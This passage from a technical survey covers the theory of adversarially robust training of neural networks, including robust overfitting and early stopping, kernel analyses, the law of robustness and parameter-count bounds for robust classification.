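The second term contains √(ρm), so it grows with the width under attack. Without an attack, ρ is zero and this dependence disappears. The functions that the linearised network can represent within a ball of weights then have complexity of order κR/√n, regardless of the width. Under attack, one has to bound the complexity of the network's worst outputs, and the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Li and Telgarsky split each attacked output into the unattacked output and the change that the attack causes. They bound the change with a net over the weights, and the size of this net introduces the factor √m. A cruder argument would give a term that grows linearly with m and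 doesn't shrink with n.

A larger width m reduces the linearisation error but increases the error from limited data. With the other quantities fixed, the best m grows like n^(3/4). Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues proved that training reaches low loss on separated data, but their proof needs a width above n⁸. At that width, √(ρm/n) is of order n^3.5, so the generalisation bound is useless.

Li and Telgarsky turn the bound into a guarantee by comparing the trained network with one that approximates a nearly optimal continuous function. They show that continuous functions can come as close to the optimal robust loss as arbitrary measurable functions can. With κ = n^(−1/6), η = n^(1/6), T = n and m = √n, the robust test loss of the trained network converges to the optimum as n grows.

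The bound converges very slowly. Let R_ε be the size of the infinitely wide network that comes within ε of the optimum. For a fixed R_ε, the linearisation error under the settings above shrinks like n^(−1/36), so halving it takes about 70 billion times as much data. For CIFAR-10, the settings give 224 neurons, which is still about 690,000 weights for 50,000 examples. But the weights have to move a distance of R = R_ε/κ, which makes the term κRd/√n 13.7 times R_ε, so the bound gives no useful information.

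The output factor κ also explains why this result doesn't conflict with the single-step attack on lazy networks. With a smaller κ, the weights must move farther to fit the labels. The lazy-regime theorem holds the constant C_0 fixed, but if the neurons share the movement equally, C_0 corresponds to R_ε/κ, which grows as κ shrinks.

### The decision threshold

A classifier can have near-optimal logistic loss under attack and still make many classification errors. Li and Telgarsky illustrate this with inputs −1 and +1, each of which has either label with probability 1/2, and an attacker who can turn either input into the other. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a robust error of 1/2, which is optimal. A function that equals −0.01 at the first input and +0.01 at the second, and stays between these values elsewhere, has a robust logistic loss almost exactly equal to the optimal ln 2. But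 the attacker can always obtain the wrong sign, so its robust error is 1.

Moving the decision threshold from 0 to −0.02 solves the problem, since the function then always predicts +1. Their Theorem 3.3 shows that changing the threshold works in general. For the logistic loss, if the robust loss exceeds its optimum by Δ, then some threshold gives a robust error within about 1.22√Δ of the optimal robust error. To guarantee an error within 5 percentage points of optimal, the loss has to be within about 0.0017 of its own optimum. The threshold may have to be nonzero, and the theorem doesn't give a way to find it.

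The guarantee also assumes that the attack always finds the worst perturbation, so that the shortfall τ in the regret bound is zero, but no one knows how to find this perturbation efficiently for neural networks. It covers only binary classification with two-layer networks. It assumes that the attacker can't change the extra constant coordinate that supplies the network's bias, and that R is known in advance. Li and Telgarsky suggest that one could instead choose the iterate with the lowest loss on a validation set, but they leave the proof to future work.

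### When more width raises robust error

It isn't clear whether the √m in the bound reflects real harm from width or only the proof technique. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives an exact formula for robust test error in a simpler model, where width does cause harm. This *random features* model is a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values, so training changes only the output weights. Inputs are Gaussian with length about √d, and labels are a linear function of the input with slope 1, plus noise. The numbers of neurons, examples and input dimensions all go to infinity in fixed proportions.

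The test error is lowest at infinite width when there is no attack, but often at a finite width when there is one. For n/d = 3, noiseless labels and ρ up to 0.5, the robust error is lowest at a width somewhat above n and rises beyond it. With noise of variance 0.5, this happens for ρ up to 0.05. With ρ = 0.1 and more data, such as n/d = 100, the robust error in one setting increases with width over the whole range. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 closely matched the formula.

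For ρ of 1 or more, the robust error rises with width, peaks at a width above n and then falls, but never below the error of a network that always outputs zero. This is less surprising given that even the true linear function does no better than outputting zero at ρ = 1. With noiseless labels, an attack of length 1 shifts the true function's output by 1, which gives a squared error of 1. The zero function has the same expected squared error because the labels have variance 1. Shrinking the true function helps only a little, since predicting half its output gives an expected error of about 0.90.

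Hassani and Javanmard chose a linear target, which a small model can already fit, so extra neurons bring little benefit. For image classification, however, Li and Telgarsky point out that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that popularised adversarial training, found lower robust test error in wider networks, especially when perturbations are small. They suggest that a robust classifier may be so complicated that only a large network can represent it. Rice and colleagues also found that robust test error shows *double descent*, rising with model size and then falling again, but that changing the network's size did not remove the overfitting during training.

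### Why long training can lose the effect of the attack

Fu and Wang extended the kernel description of ordinary training to adversarial training of deep networks. They replaced PGD with a continuous attack that starts at x_i and follows the gradient of the loss for a time S, without projecting back into a ball. The rate η_i(t) at which it follows the gradient controls the strength of the attack.

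For squared loss, the linearised version of this attack multiplies the residual f − y at x_i by exp(G_i η_i(t) S), where G_i is the squared length of the initial network's gradient with respect to the input at x_i. The factor is exponential because the residual grows at a rate proportional to itself as the attack moves the input. Training then updates the weights with the enlarged residual.

The attack therefore acts like a clock that runs faster for example i. In ordinary training, every clock reads t at time t. In adversarial training, the clock of example i reads

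Ξ_i(t) = ∫ exp(G_i η_i(s) S) ds, with s running from 0 to t

Let X be the list of training inputs, K(x, X) the row of kernel values between x and these inputs, and K the n × n kernel matrix. If Ξ(t) is the diagonal matrix of clock readings, the network's output at any input x is

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−KΞ(t))) (y − f_0(X))

Suppose there is one training example with label 1 and K = 0.5, the initial output is zero, and the attack doubles the residual. At t = 2, the output is 0.63 after ordinary training and 0.86 after adversarial training. At t = 20, both are almost exactly 1. With several examples, the relative speeds at which training proceeds on each one determine which labels the network fits first. Fu and Wang prove that, for sufficiently small perturbations, e^(−KΞ(t)) goes to zero as training continues indefinitely, and the network becomes the same interpolant that ordinary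 training produces. They call this *degeneration* and argue that it is the main cause of robust overfitting.

The conclusion depends heavily on the linearised model. In that model, each weight update uses the gradient at the original training input x_i but the residual at the attacked input. The learned function is therefore f_0 plus a weighted sum of the n functions K(x_i, ·), and when K is invertible, only one such sum fits all the labels. Actual adversarial training uses the gradient at the attacked input, so it can learn more functions, including ones that stay flat over the whole perturbation ball.

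The attack also weakens as the network fits the labels, unless η_i grows to compensate, because the gradient of the squared loss with respect to the input is proportional to the residual. If the network fits an example exactly, the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the input unchanged. The PGD attack that Rice and colleagues describe starts at a random point and takes steps of fixed size, so it doesn't weaken in this way.

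Fu and Wang assume a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and prove that the linearised model is accurate over any fixed period of training as the layer widths and input dimension go to infinity. The theorem explains why robustness could disappear in this limit, but it doesn't predict when this happens in a network of finite size.

### Choosing the clocks directly

If the clocks determine robustness, one can choose them directly without running adversarial training. Fu and Wang's algorithm for this, *Adv-NTK*, uses the formula above to build an infinitely wide network from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with one adjustable clock reading for each image and class. It then attacks 2,000 held-out images with PGD and adjusts the readings to lower the loss on the attacked images.

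The table gives robust test accuracy in percent at radius 8/255, averaged over three runs. "Finite-width" means ordinary-sized networks after adversarial training on the same 12,000 images, and "kernel interpolant" means the infinitely wide network after infinitely long standard training.

| Network | Finite-width | Kernel interpolant | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, depth 3 | 26.93 | 2.81 | 23.45 |
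| Fully connected, depth 5 | 21.05 | 4.74 | 21.90 |
| Fully connected, depth 10 | 10.00 | 10.04 | 20.21 |
| Convolutional, depth 3 | 12.62 | 1.31 | 26.79 |
| Convolutional, depth 10 | 10.00 | 3.50 | 13.13 |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most informative, since both networks use the same kernel. For the first network, changing the clock readings raises robust accuracy from 2.81% to 23.45%, so the kernel isn't the only cause of the interpolant's low accuracy. Comparisons with the finite-width column are less reliable. A network that always predicts the same class gets a robust accuracy of 10.00%, so the finite-width baselines at depth 10 had failed to train.

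None of these accuracies is high. Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% at the same radius with early stopping, although they used the full CIFAR-10 training set and a more capable architecture.

### Flat at the training inputs, steep between them

*Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) reaches a different solution. It minimises the robust squared loss plus λ times the squared RKHS norm over functions in a kernel's RKHS, and lets both ρ and λ go to zero. Its attack also moves the point where the function is evaluated, so the solution can become flat in response.

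The result depends on the ratio λ/ρ². If λ is much larger than ρ² but still small compared with ρ, the solution is close to the ordinary interpolant. If λ is much smaller than ρ², the solution fits every label and, to first order, has zero slope at every training input. This protects the training inputs against small attacks, but the function must change more steeply elsewhere to fit the labels.

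Consider two inputs at −1 and +1 on a line, with labels −1 and +1. The straight line f(t) = t fits them with slope 1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits them with zero slope at both inputs is f(t) = (3t − t³)/2, whose slope is 1.5 at the centre. So training against the attack makes the function flatter at the training inputs but 50% steeper halfway between them, where a new input might lie.

Zhang and Li prove a version of this for two nearby inputs and a linear target. A penalty λ of order ρ² gives a lower test error and a smaller maximum slope than ordinary interpolation, while a much smaller λ gives higher values of both. For general kernels with enough data, they prove only that too small a penalty increases the maximum slope.

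They also ran adversarial training without a penalty on 50 synthetic examples. The test error fell from 0.238 after 10 iterations to 0.136 after 1,000 and then rose to 0.151 after 30,000. The maximum slope was also lowest at 1,000 iterations and had risen by about 24% at 30,000. This looks like robust overfitting, although the test error was measured on unattacked inputs.

The evidence on real data is weaker. For handwritten digits, Zhang and Li tested only training with random noise, which has nearly the same limiting formula as adversarial training. When the task was to distinguish 2s from 7s, the test error was 0.1603 at the best penalty and 0.1615 at the smallest one they tried, compared with 0.2149 for ordinary kernel regression. The theory predicts that too small a penalty does worse than ordinary regression, and they suspect that numerical problems explain the mismatch.

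Fu and Wang conclude that long adversarial training degenerates to the ordinary interpolant, while Zhang and Li conclude that it ends at a function that can be steeper. The difference comes from whether training can use the gradient at the attacked input. One could test which account is better by checking whether the slope of a wide network at its training inputs goes to zero during long adversarial training.

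### Overfitting without an attack during training

Noisy labels alone can also make an overfitted network vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* proves this for ordinary training, with attacks only at test time. It studies regression in a fixed input dimension d, with labels equal to a smooth function plus noise. Its results concern infinitely wide deep ReLU networks trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), and the early-stopping result also holds for sufficiently wide finite networks. The network consists of two identical halves with opposite signs, so its initial output is zero. This removes the random initial function that made the lazy networks of the previous section vulnerable.

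The target lies in a *Sobolev space* of smoothness s, which roughly means that its derivatives up to order s have a finite average square. The *minimax* risk is the lowest worst-case risk that any method can guarantee over all such targets of bounded size. Under attack it is of order

ρ^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The second term is the usual error from learning from n noisy examples. More data can't reduce the first term, because even the true function gives a different value after the attacker moves the input. The RKHS of the kernel in this paper is the Sobolev space with s = (d+1)/2. For d = 10, s = 5.5 and ρ = 0.05, with constants set to 1, the first term exceeds the second beyond about 93,000 examples.

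If s > d/2, gradient flow stopped at time t* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) reaches this rate. For d = 10, s = 5.5 and n = 10,000, the stopping time is about 125. Getting the best possible rate in this setting doesn't require adversarial training, although constants could still matter a great deal.

The result reverses if training continues until the network fits every noisy label. The network then becomes the *minimum-norm interpolant*, the function with the smallest RKHS norm that fits all the labels. With Gaussian noise, its adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nρ^d), which diverges when the number of training inputs per perturbation ball grows without limit.

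The attacker can move the test input to the training input in the ball with the largest label noise, which an interpolant reproduces exactly. For n = 10,000 evenly spread inputs on the unit interval and ρ = 0.05, the ball contains about 1,000 training inputs, and the largest of 1,000 Gaussian noise values is typically about 3.2 standard deviations. Averaging the error over random test inputs can hide such spikes. The paper gives an example of a kernel whose interpolant has a vanishing average error as n grows, while its adversarial risk diverges.

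This mechanism requires many training inputs in each ball. In ten dimensions, with the same n and ρ, the expected number is about 2.5 × 10^(−9). The bound is then uninformative, and for typical photographs the balls contain no other training images. The theorem therefore doesn't explain robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, although the paper's experiments suggest that overfitting can hurt in higher dimensions too. On synthetic data in one and five dimensions and on a medical dataset with ten input variables, the adversarial risk fell and then rose with training time. It rose sharply in one dimension and levelled off at a high value in the other two cases.

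### When to stop

The theories define the stopping point in different ways:

| Result | Training | Where to stop | What happens with longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Telgarsky | adversarial, optimal attack | before the weights leave a ball around initialisation | the theorem no longer applies |
| Fu and Wang | adversarial, gradient-flow attack | at a finite time, with no formula | the effect of the attack disappears |
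| Zhang and Li | adversarial, small perturbations | at a penalty of order ρ² | the function gets steeper between training inputs |
| *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* | ordinary | at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) | the risk diverges if the data are dense enough |

Li and Telgarsky stop training early because their proof requires the weights to stay near initialisation, not to prevent robust overfitting. They expect to stop long before robust test error starts to rise. Their theorem doesn't show whether a network trained beyond the lazy regime but stopped before that rise would do better or worse.

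Converting the penalty into a training time makes the last two rows comparable. In ordinary kernel regression, stopping at time t has roughly the same effect as a penalty of 1/t, so a penalty of order ρ² corresponds to a time of order 1/ρ², which is 400 for ρ = 0.05. If the same conversion holds for adversarial training, the stopping time of Zhang and Li depends on the strength of the attack but not explicitly on the number of examples, n. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, the stopping time depends on n and not on ρ. They differ because the first analysis is about fitting the attack and the second is about fitting noise. Neither formula covers adversarial training on noisy labels, which involves both.

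The formula in the second analysis also requires the smoothness s of the target, which isn't known in practice. The paper gives a method that adapts to unknown smoothness, but it chooses a penalty in kernel regression and then filters the result, rather than choosing when to stop training a network. For the same range of n, the theory also leaves a large gap between the recommended stopping time and the time after which the lower bound on the risk applies. With n = 10,000 and d = 10, the recommended time is about 125, while the lower bound applies only after about 2.5 million, even if the data are dense enough.

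For a real network, the usual solution is to measure robust error on held-out data during training and keep the best checkpoint. Adv-NTK also uses held-out data, but to set the effective training times directly. Both methods depend on the attack used to measure robust error. If PGD misses the worst perturbations of the held-out inputs, the checkpoint with the lowest measured error may not be the most robust.

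## How much capacity robustness requires

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rice and colleagues, the network misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images at its best checkpoint. The network may have been too small. The convergence theorems can't settle this, because the enormous widths they assume come from the proof techniques and from keeping the weights near initialisation. Other researchers have studied how large a network must be for a robust setting of its weights to exist, regardless of how that setting is found.

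The number of parameters needed depends on where the network has to be robust. If the n training inputs are well separated, roughly n·d parameters are enough for robust interpolation, which requires robustness only in the perturbation balls around those inputs. Robust generalisation requires robustness in the balls around almost every input the data distribution can produce, which in the worst case takes a number of parameters exponential in d.

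### Why balls are harder to fit than points

A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points +1 or −1, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane, for example, shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

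Gao and colleagues use the VC dimension to compare ordinary and robust interpolation. They consider every labelling of every set of n inputs that lie more than 2ρ apart, so that no two perturbation balls overlap. A class that can fit the inputs alone in all these cases needs a VC dimension of at least n. Four-layer networks with order n parameters can do this, and their VC dimension is at most order n log n. But a class that can correctly label every point in the perturbation balls in all these cases needs a VC dimension of at least order n·d.

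The proof constructs nd/2 points that such a class must shatter:

1. Place n/2 cluster centres on a line, 6ρ apart.
2. Around each centre c, place the d points c + τe_j, where e_j is the unit vector along coordinate j and τ is a small number.
3. Choose any labels y_1, …, y_d for the points in a cluster. The plane through c perpendicular to the vector (y_1, …, y_d) separates the positive points from the negative ones, because the inner product of this vector with τe_j is τy_j.
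4. Place a ball of radius ρ on each side of the plane, almost touching it at c. If τ is less than 2ρ/√d, each ball contains every cluster point on its side.
5. There are now two balls per cluster and n balls in total, and none overlap. By assumption, some classifier in the class gives each ball its correct label throughout, so it also gives all nd/2 points the chosen labels.

τ = 0.03ρ is small enough when d = 3,072. The factor d appears because each ball can be positioned in d dimensions, so the placement of n balls can force arbitrary labels on far more than n points.

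For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, nd is about 1.5 × 10^8. With all constants set to 1, n log n is about 540,000. But the theorem concerns a class that can fit every labelling of every separated dataset, and a network that fits only the actual CIFAR-10 labels could be much smaller.

### From VC dimension to parameters

A lower bound on the VC dimension gives a lower bound on the number of parameters, which depends on the network's depth. A ReLU network with P parameters and H layers has a VC dimension of at most order H·P·log P. If the constant in this bound is 1, a VC dimension of 1.5 × 10^8 requires about 5 million parameters in two layers, or 1.1 million in ten. By comparison, the network of ramps that fits the balls with two neurons per training input has about 3 × 10^8 hidden weights.

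If depth is unlimited, the VC dimension can grow like P², so the bound requires only about √(nd) parameters, or 12,400 for CIFAR-10. Ordinary interpolation requires about √n, or 224, plus the weights that connect the network to its input. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) note that √n is also enough for robustness, up to logarithmic factors, when the input dimension is small.

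Kim and colleagues also show that the requirement depends strongly on the size of the balls. Let r be the perturbation radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled training inputs, so that the balls touch at r = 1. They prove the √(nd) bound for r above √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9998 for CIFAR-10. For smaller r, the VC argument gives √(n/(1 − r²)). If the perturbation radius ρ is 0.05 and the closest differently labelled images are 0.6 apart, then r = 1/6 and the bound is 227, hardly more than for ordinary interpolation. The factor d therefore appears in the VC bound only when differently labelled balls almost touch.

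A different argument gives a stronger bound at moderate r. Suppose the training set consists of the origin, with one label, and the d unit vectors e_1, …, e_d, with the other label. The smallest distance between differently labelled inputs is 1, so each ball has radius r/2. If the first hidden layer has w neurons, the network's output depends on the input only through w inner products, and therefore only on the input's projection onto a subspace of at most w dimensions.

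The squared lengths of the projections of the d vectors e_j onto this subspace add up to at most w, so at least one of them is at most w/d. If w is less than r²d, that projection is shorter than r. An attacker can then add half of the projection to the origin and subtract half from e_j, which moves each input by less than r/2 and gives both the same w inner products. The network must then give them the same output, although their labels differ. So the first layer needs at least r²d neurons, each with d weights.

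The table shows the bounds of Kim and colleagues for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, with constants set to 1 and logarithms omitted.

| r | Parameters needed in the worst case | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3,400 | 20,000 |
| 1/6 | 265,000 | 3.6 × 10^8 |
| 1/2 | 2.4 million | 2.9 × 10^10 |

For extremely small r, below 1/(5n√d), robust interpolation needs no more parameters than ordinary interpolation, up to logarithmic factors. At realistic values of r, the upper and lower bounds on the number of parameters needed differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

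Part of this gap comes from how one counts. Kim and colleagues count every entry of every weight matrix, including zeros. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* counts only nonzero weights and proves that order

nd·log(d/ρ) + n·polylog(n/ρ)

of them suffice for zero robust training error, where polylog stands for a power of the logarithm. The result holds for r below 1/2 and inputs in the unit ball. For CIFAR-10 and ρ = 0.05, the first term is about 1.7 × 10^9.

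### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure a function's robustness by its *Lipschitz constant* L, the most its output can change per unit of distance the input moves. If the function equals exactly +1 or −1 at every training input, an attacker must move a training input by at least 1/L to change the sign of the output.

Their theorem concerns a class of functions with p parameters, trained on noisy labels. Let σ² be the average variance of the label for a given input. Any function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − Δ, for some Δ > 0, satisfies

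L ≥ (Δ/σ)·√(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms. The bound holds with high probability over the data, for all functions in the class at once. Fitting the labels this closely with a constant L therefore requires about nd parameters, which Bubeck and Sellke call a *universal law of robustness*. With n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and the other factors set to 1, a model with 1.5 million parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, and one with 15 million has at least 3.2.

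Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and choose one function f before drawing the data. To fit the labels exactly, f must equal +1 at about half of the inputs and −1 at the rest. But if f has a small Lipschitz constant L and the dimension d is high, its values at random inputs typically stay within about L/√d of their mean. At a random input, at least one of the values +1 and −1 therefore has probability at most about exp(−d/L²), so the probability that f fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

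A class with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but only about e^p if we ignore small differences in output and a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits the data is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²). The law follows because this probability is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L².

About nd parameters are also enough for random inputs on the unit sphere, since these are almost always at least 1 apart in high dimensions unless n is enormous. Around each training input x_i, one can place a smooth bump of height y_i that falls to zero at distance 1. The sum of the bumps fits every label with a constant L and requires storing only n inputs and n labels, or n(d + 1) numbers. With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This brings the inputs closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper, and their slope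 increases by exactly the amount the law requires.

### What the law assumes

The first assumption is that the labels are noisy. Without noise, a small model might contain the true labelling function, and so fit the data perfectly and still be smooth. The need for nd parameters arises only when training pushes the loss below the noise level, so stopping earlier might avoid it. Bubeck and Sellke think the success of early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments confirms this.

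The theorem also requires the size of the weights to be at most polynomial in n and d. This limit is necessary for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. For two-layer networks, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had earlier conjectured that the law holds without a limit on the weights' size. A two-layer network with m neurons has about md weights, so their conjecture is that L ≥ c√(n/m) for some constant c.

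Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves this conjecture up to a logarithm for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. With unlimited weights, the parameter set is unbounded and can't be covered by finitely many points, so Shmalo covers the set of functions instead. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the function along one plane, and at a typical point of that plane no other neuron has a kink that could cancel it. The slope therefore jumps there by the kink's coefficient. In a function with Lipschitz constant L, the slope can jump by at most 2L, so a small L limits every coefficient, however large the original weights are. The argument doesn't apply to smooth activations, which have no kinks.

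The preprint also describes a two-layer ReLU network of width 2n that fits widely separated inputs with a constant L. Together, the two results show that two-layer networks need roughly one neuron per training example, up to a logarithmic factor, to fit noisy labels smoothly.

The other main assumption, *isoperimetry*, concerns the inputs. It requires that for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

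P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

for a constant c. Gaussian inputs, suitably scaled, and uniform inputs on a sphere satisfy this, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions. The factor d in the exponent is the source of the factor d in the law. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) compares the condition with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of bounded random variables that has no such factor. Isoperimetry gives a faster decay only if L is below √(d/c), which is about 55 for d = 3,072 and c = 1.

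*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes this assumption. More, Das and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Order Matter* that under the resulting bound, L grows at least like n^(1/d) for arbitrary bounded data. With 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 224 in two dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions, so without an assumption about the inputs, the law barely constrains L for images.

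*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes other conditions. It covers log-concave input distributions, mixtures of dissimilar components, networks with several outputs, and dependent training examples drawn from a Markov chain.

The original theorem wouldn't formally cover CIFAR-10 even if images satisfied isoperimetry. It requires 10⁴·k·ln(8k/p₀) to be at most nΔ², where k is the number of mixture components and p₀ is the allowed failure probability. With one component and p₀ = 0.01, the left side is about 67,000. The right side is less than 50,000, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and Δ is below 1. The constants are probably loose, but the CIFAR-10 figures above still show only how the law scales, not how large a network needs to be.

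Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compare the law with an MNIST experiment from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. As the networks grew, robust test accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With n = 60,000 images and d = 784 pixels, nd is 47 million. But the images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an *effective dimension* between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters.

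That prediction is closer than the traditional rule of one parameter per example, but the comparison is a weak test because the predicted range spans a factor of ten and the published estimates they cite put the dimension only slightly above 10. They call their discussion highly speculative and note that the experiment measured robust test accuracy under pixel-wise attacks, which the law doesn't describe. The same reasoning for ImageNet, with 14 million images, gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of 2021.

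### From training inputs to new ones

Neither the VC bound nor the law of robustness limits the error on new attacked inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust test error a "fantastic open problem".

More and colleagues try to connect them. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and mean squared training error E, moving a training input by ρ changes its output by at most Lρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√E + Lρ)². The robust test loss is at least the label noise σ². For σ² = 0.2, E = 0.05, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the robust training loss is at most 0.075, so the robust test loss exceeds it by at least 0.125.

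This gap comes from noise in the labels, and without an attack the same calculation gives a larger gap of 0.15. The result therefore doesn't show whether a smooth function will be robust on new inputs. To explain high robust test error, one has to show that robustness itself is hard to achieve away from the training set.

### An exponential lower bound for simple data

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* gives one such explanation. It considers two classes, A and B, in the d-dimensional unit cube. Every point of A is at least a distance δ from every point of B, and the attack radius is a fraction c < 1 of δ/2. A perfectly robust classifier then exists. Write d_A(x) and d_B(x) for the distances from x to the two classes, and take the sign of

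(d_B(x) − d_A(x))/(d_A(x) + d_B(x)).

This function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/δ, so it is also smooth. But such a function is hard to represent with a network of reasonable size.

If separation is the only assumption, some pairs of classes require a network of size about δ^(−d/2), even without an attack. This bound is too pessimistic for photographs, since networks of moderate size classify new photographs well when nobody attacks them. The main theorem therefore assumes much simpler data, in which a hyperplane separates the classes. Without an attack, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a hyperplane with test error β from on the order of d/β² examples.

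Under attack, the result changes completely. The paper's Theorem 4.3 shows that for small δ there are two linearly separable classes, at least δ apart, for which every ReLU network with fewer than order

δ^(−(d−1)/6)

parameters has a robust test error above a positive constant. With δ = 0.1, d = 100 and the hidden constant set to 1, this is about 3 × 10^16 parameters. The theorem holds for every c between 0 and 1, so a very weak attack is enough. The data distribution must give every part of the two classes at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have under a uniform distribution, and the constant is proportional to that fraction.

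The proof takes δ = 0.1 and measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate. It uses a grid of 10^(d−1) points, with 10 positions along each of the first d − 1 coordinates, and gives each point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is very slightly above 1/2 for points labeled +1 and very slightly below 1/2 for points labeled −1, so the plane where it equals 1/2 separates the classes.

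An attacker can set the last coordinate to exactly 1/2. The only information about the label left in the input is then the input's position on the grid, where the labels are arbitrary. A robust network must therefore reproduce 10^(d−1) arbitrary labels from the other coordinates. A counting argument shows that this requires a VC dimension of at least 0.05 × 10^(d−1), even if the network may get 10% of the labels wrong.

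The exponent 1/6 comes from a bound on VC dimension. Each choice of labels may need a different network of size M, but all these networks fit inside one larger network with order M³ parameters. That network can produce every labeling of the grid points, so its VC dimension is at least the number of grid points. Its VC dimension is also at most of order (M³)² = M⁶, so M must be at least about the sixth root of the number of grid points.

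The argument applies to any model class whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, not only to ReLU networks. It also implies that far more parameters are needed than for robust interpolation, where on the order of nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, suffice for zero robust training error.

A plane separates the classes in the proof, but it passes extremely close to every data point. An attacker can therefore erase the feature that the simple classifier uses, and the labels are random with respect to the remaining features. The labels of real photographs, such as those of cats and ships, are unlikely to become random when a single fragile feature is removed. The theorem shows that separation between classes and a simple ordinary classifier aren't enough to guarantee a small robust network, but it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 requires a huge one.

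An infinitely large network would also fail on the grid if it were trained on a realistic number of examples. At a grid point without a training example, both labels are equally likely after the attack, so no learning method can do better than guessing. With d = 100 there are 10^99 grid points, and learning most of their labels would take about that many examples.

### When data occupy few dimensions

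Images have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* cites evidence that MNIST images have an intrinsic dimension of about 10. If the data lie on a well-behaved curved surface of dimension k, a network with order

((1 − c)δ/(2√d))^(−k′), up to logarithms,

parameters can reach zero robust test error, where k′ is of order k·log d. The number of pixels no longer appears directly in the exponent, only through its logarithm. The matching lower bound has the form (δ√(d/k))^(−k/2), so for small enough δ the size is still exponential in k.

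For MNIST, these formulas barely narrow down how many parameters robustness requires. With k = 10, d = 784, δ = 0.1, c = 1/2 and all constants set to 1, the lower bound is 2 parameters and the upper bound is about 10^203. The lower bound is so low because δ√(d/k) is 0.89, close to 1. If δ were 0.03, the lower bound would rise to about 750.

The upper bound also assumes that the attacker keeps the input on the surface. An attack that can change every pixel usually isn't restricted in this way, and the network may assign any label to an input just off the surface. The result therefore supports the idea that low intrinsic dimension reduces the capacity that robustness requires, but only for attacks that produce plausible images.

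### Too few examples

A shortage of data can cause high robust test error even when a tiny model would be enough to classify robustly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for inputs drawn from two Gaussian clouds, one for each label. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, their result shows that when an attack can change every coordinate slightly, robust learning can require on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, where d is the input dimension.

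A simple calculation shows where √d comes from. Let the clouds for labels +1 and −1 be centred at θ and −θ, where each of the d coordinates of θ is +1 or −1. Each coordinate of a data point has Gaussian noise with standard deviation d^(1/4)/2. For d = 3,072 that is about 3.7, so a single coordinate predicts the label poorly, but all of them together predict it well.

A learner can estimate θ from one example by multiplying the input by its label. It then classifies a new input by the sign of its inner product with this estimate. For a new input with label +1, the inner product is about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 800, so the learner almost never makes a mistake.

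An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.5 can lower the inner product by half the sum of the absolute values of the estimate's coordinates. With only one example, these coordinates are mostly noise and average about 3.1 in absolute value, so the attack can lower the inner product by about 4,700, which is more than the whole signal.

Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the estimate, so the average absolute value of its coordinates falls to about 1.3 and the attack lowers the inner product by only 1,900. This leaves a signal of about 1,100 with a standard deviation of about 320, so the learner is reliable again. To keep the noise in the estimate fixed, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the variance of the noise in each coordinate, which is √d/4.

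This classifier has only d parameters, and extra parameters wouldn't help it. But on the grid data, a small network can't represent a robust classifier even if all the labels are known. Measurements on real images have to separate these two causes and account for robust overfitting.

### What larger networks achieve in practice

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* cites networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 that reach nearly 100% robust training accuracy but still have high robust test error. Gao and colleagues likewise observed that extra capacity helps reduce the training loss but improves robust generalisation much less.

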